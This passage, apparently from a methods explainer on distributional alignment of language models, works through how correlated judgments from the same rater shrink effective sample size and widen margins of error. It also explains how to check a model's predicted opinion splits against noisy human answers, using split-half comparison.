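where c measures how alike one person's judgments are, from 0 to 1. Suppose c is 0.1. A hundred people who each make ten comparisons are worth about 526 independent judgments, which gives a margin of 4.3 points on an evenly split result. Ten people who each make 100 comparisons are worth only 92, with a margin of 10.2 points. A developer who ignored the difference would report 3.1 points in both cases. Most gains from reweighting have been so small that even the larger test could miss them.

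Finally, the developer should check calibration, meaning whether the model's predicted split on each question matches the split among real members of the group. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) criticises an earlier method that combines simulated communities in proportion to their population shares, because it assumes that each simulation represents its community well, which is hard to test. Real answers make the comparison possible, but they are noisy. If only ten people answer each question and opinion is evenly divided, their split will be about 13 points from the truth on average, so even a perfect model would appear to be that far off. The developer can estimate this noise by comparing one random half of the human judges with the other.
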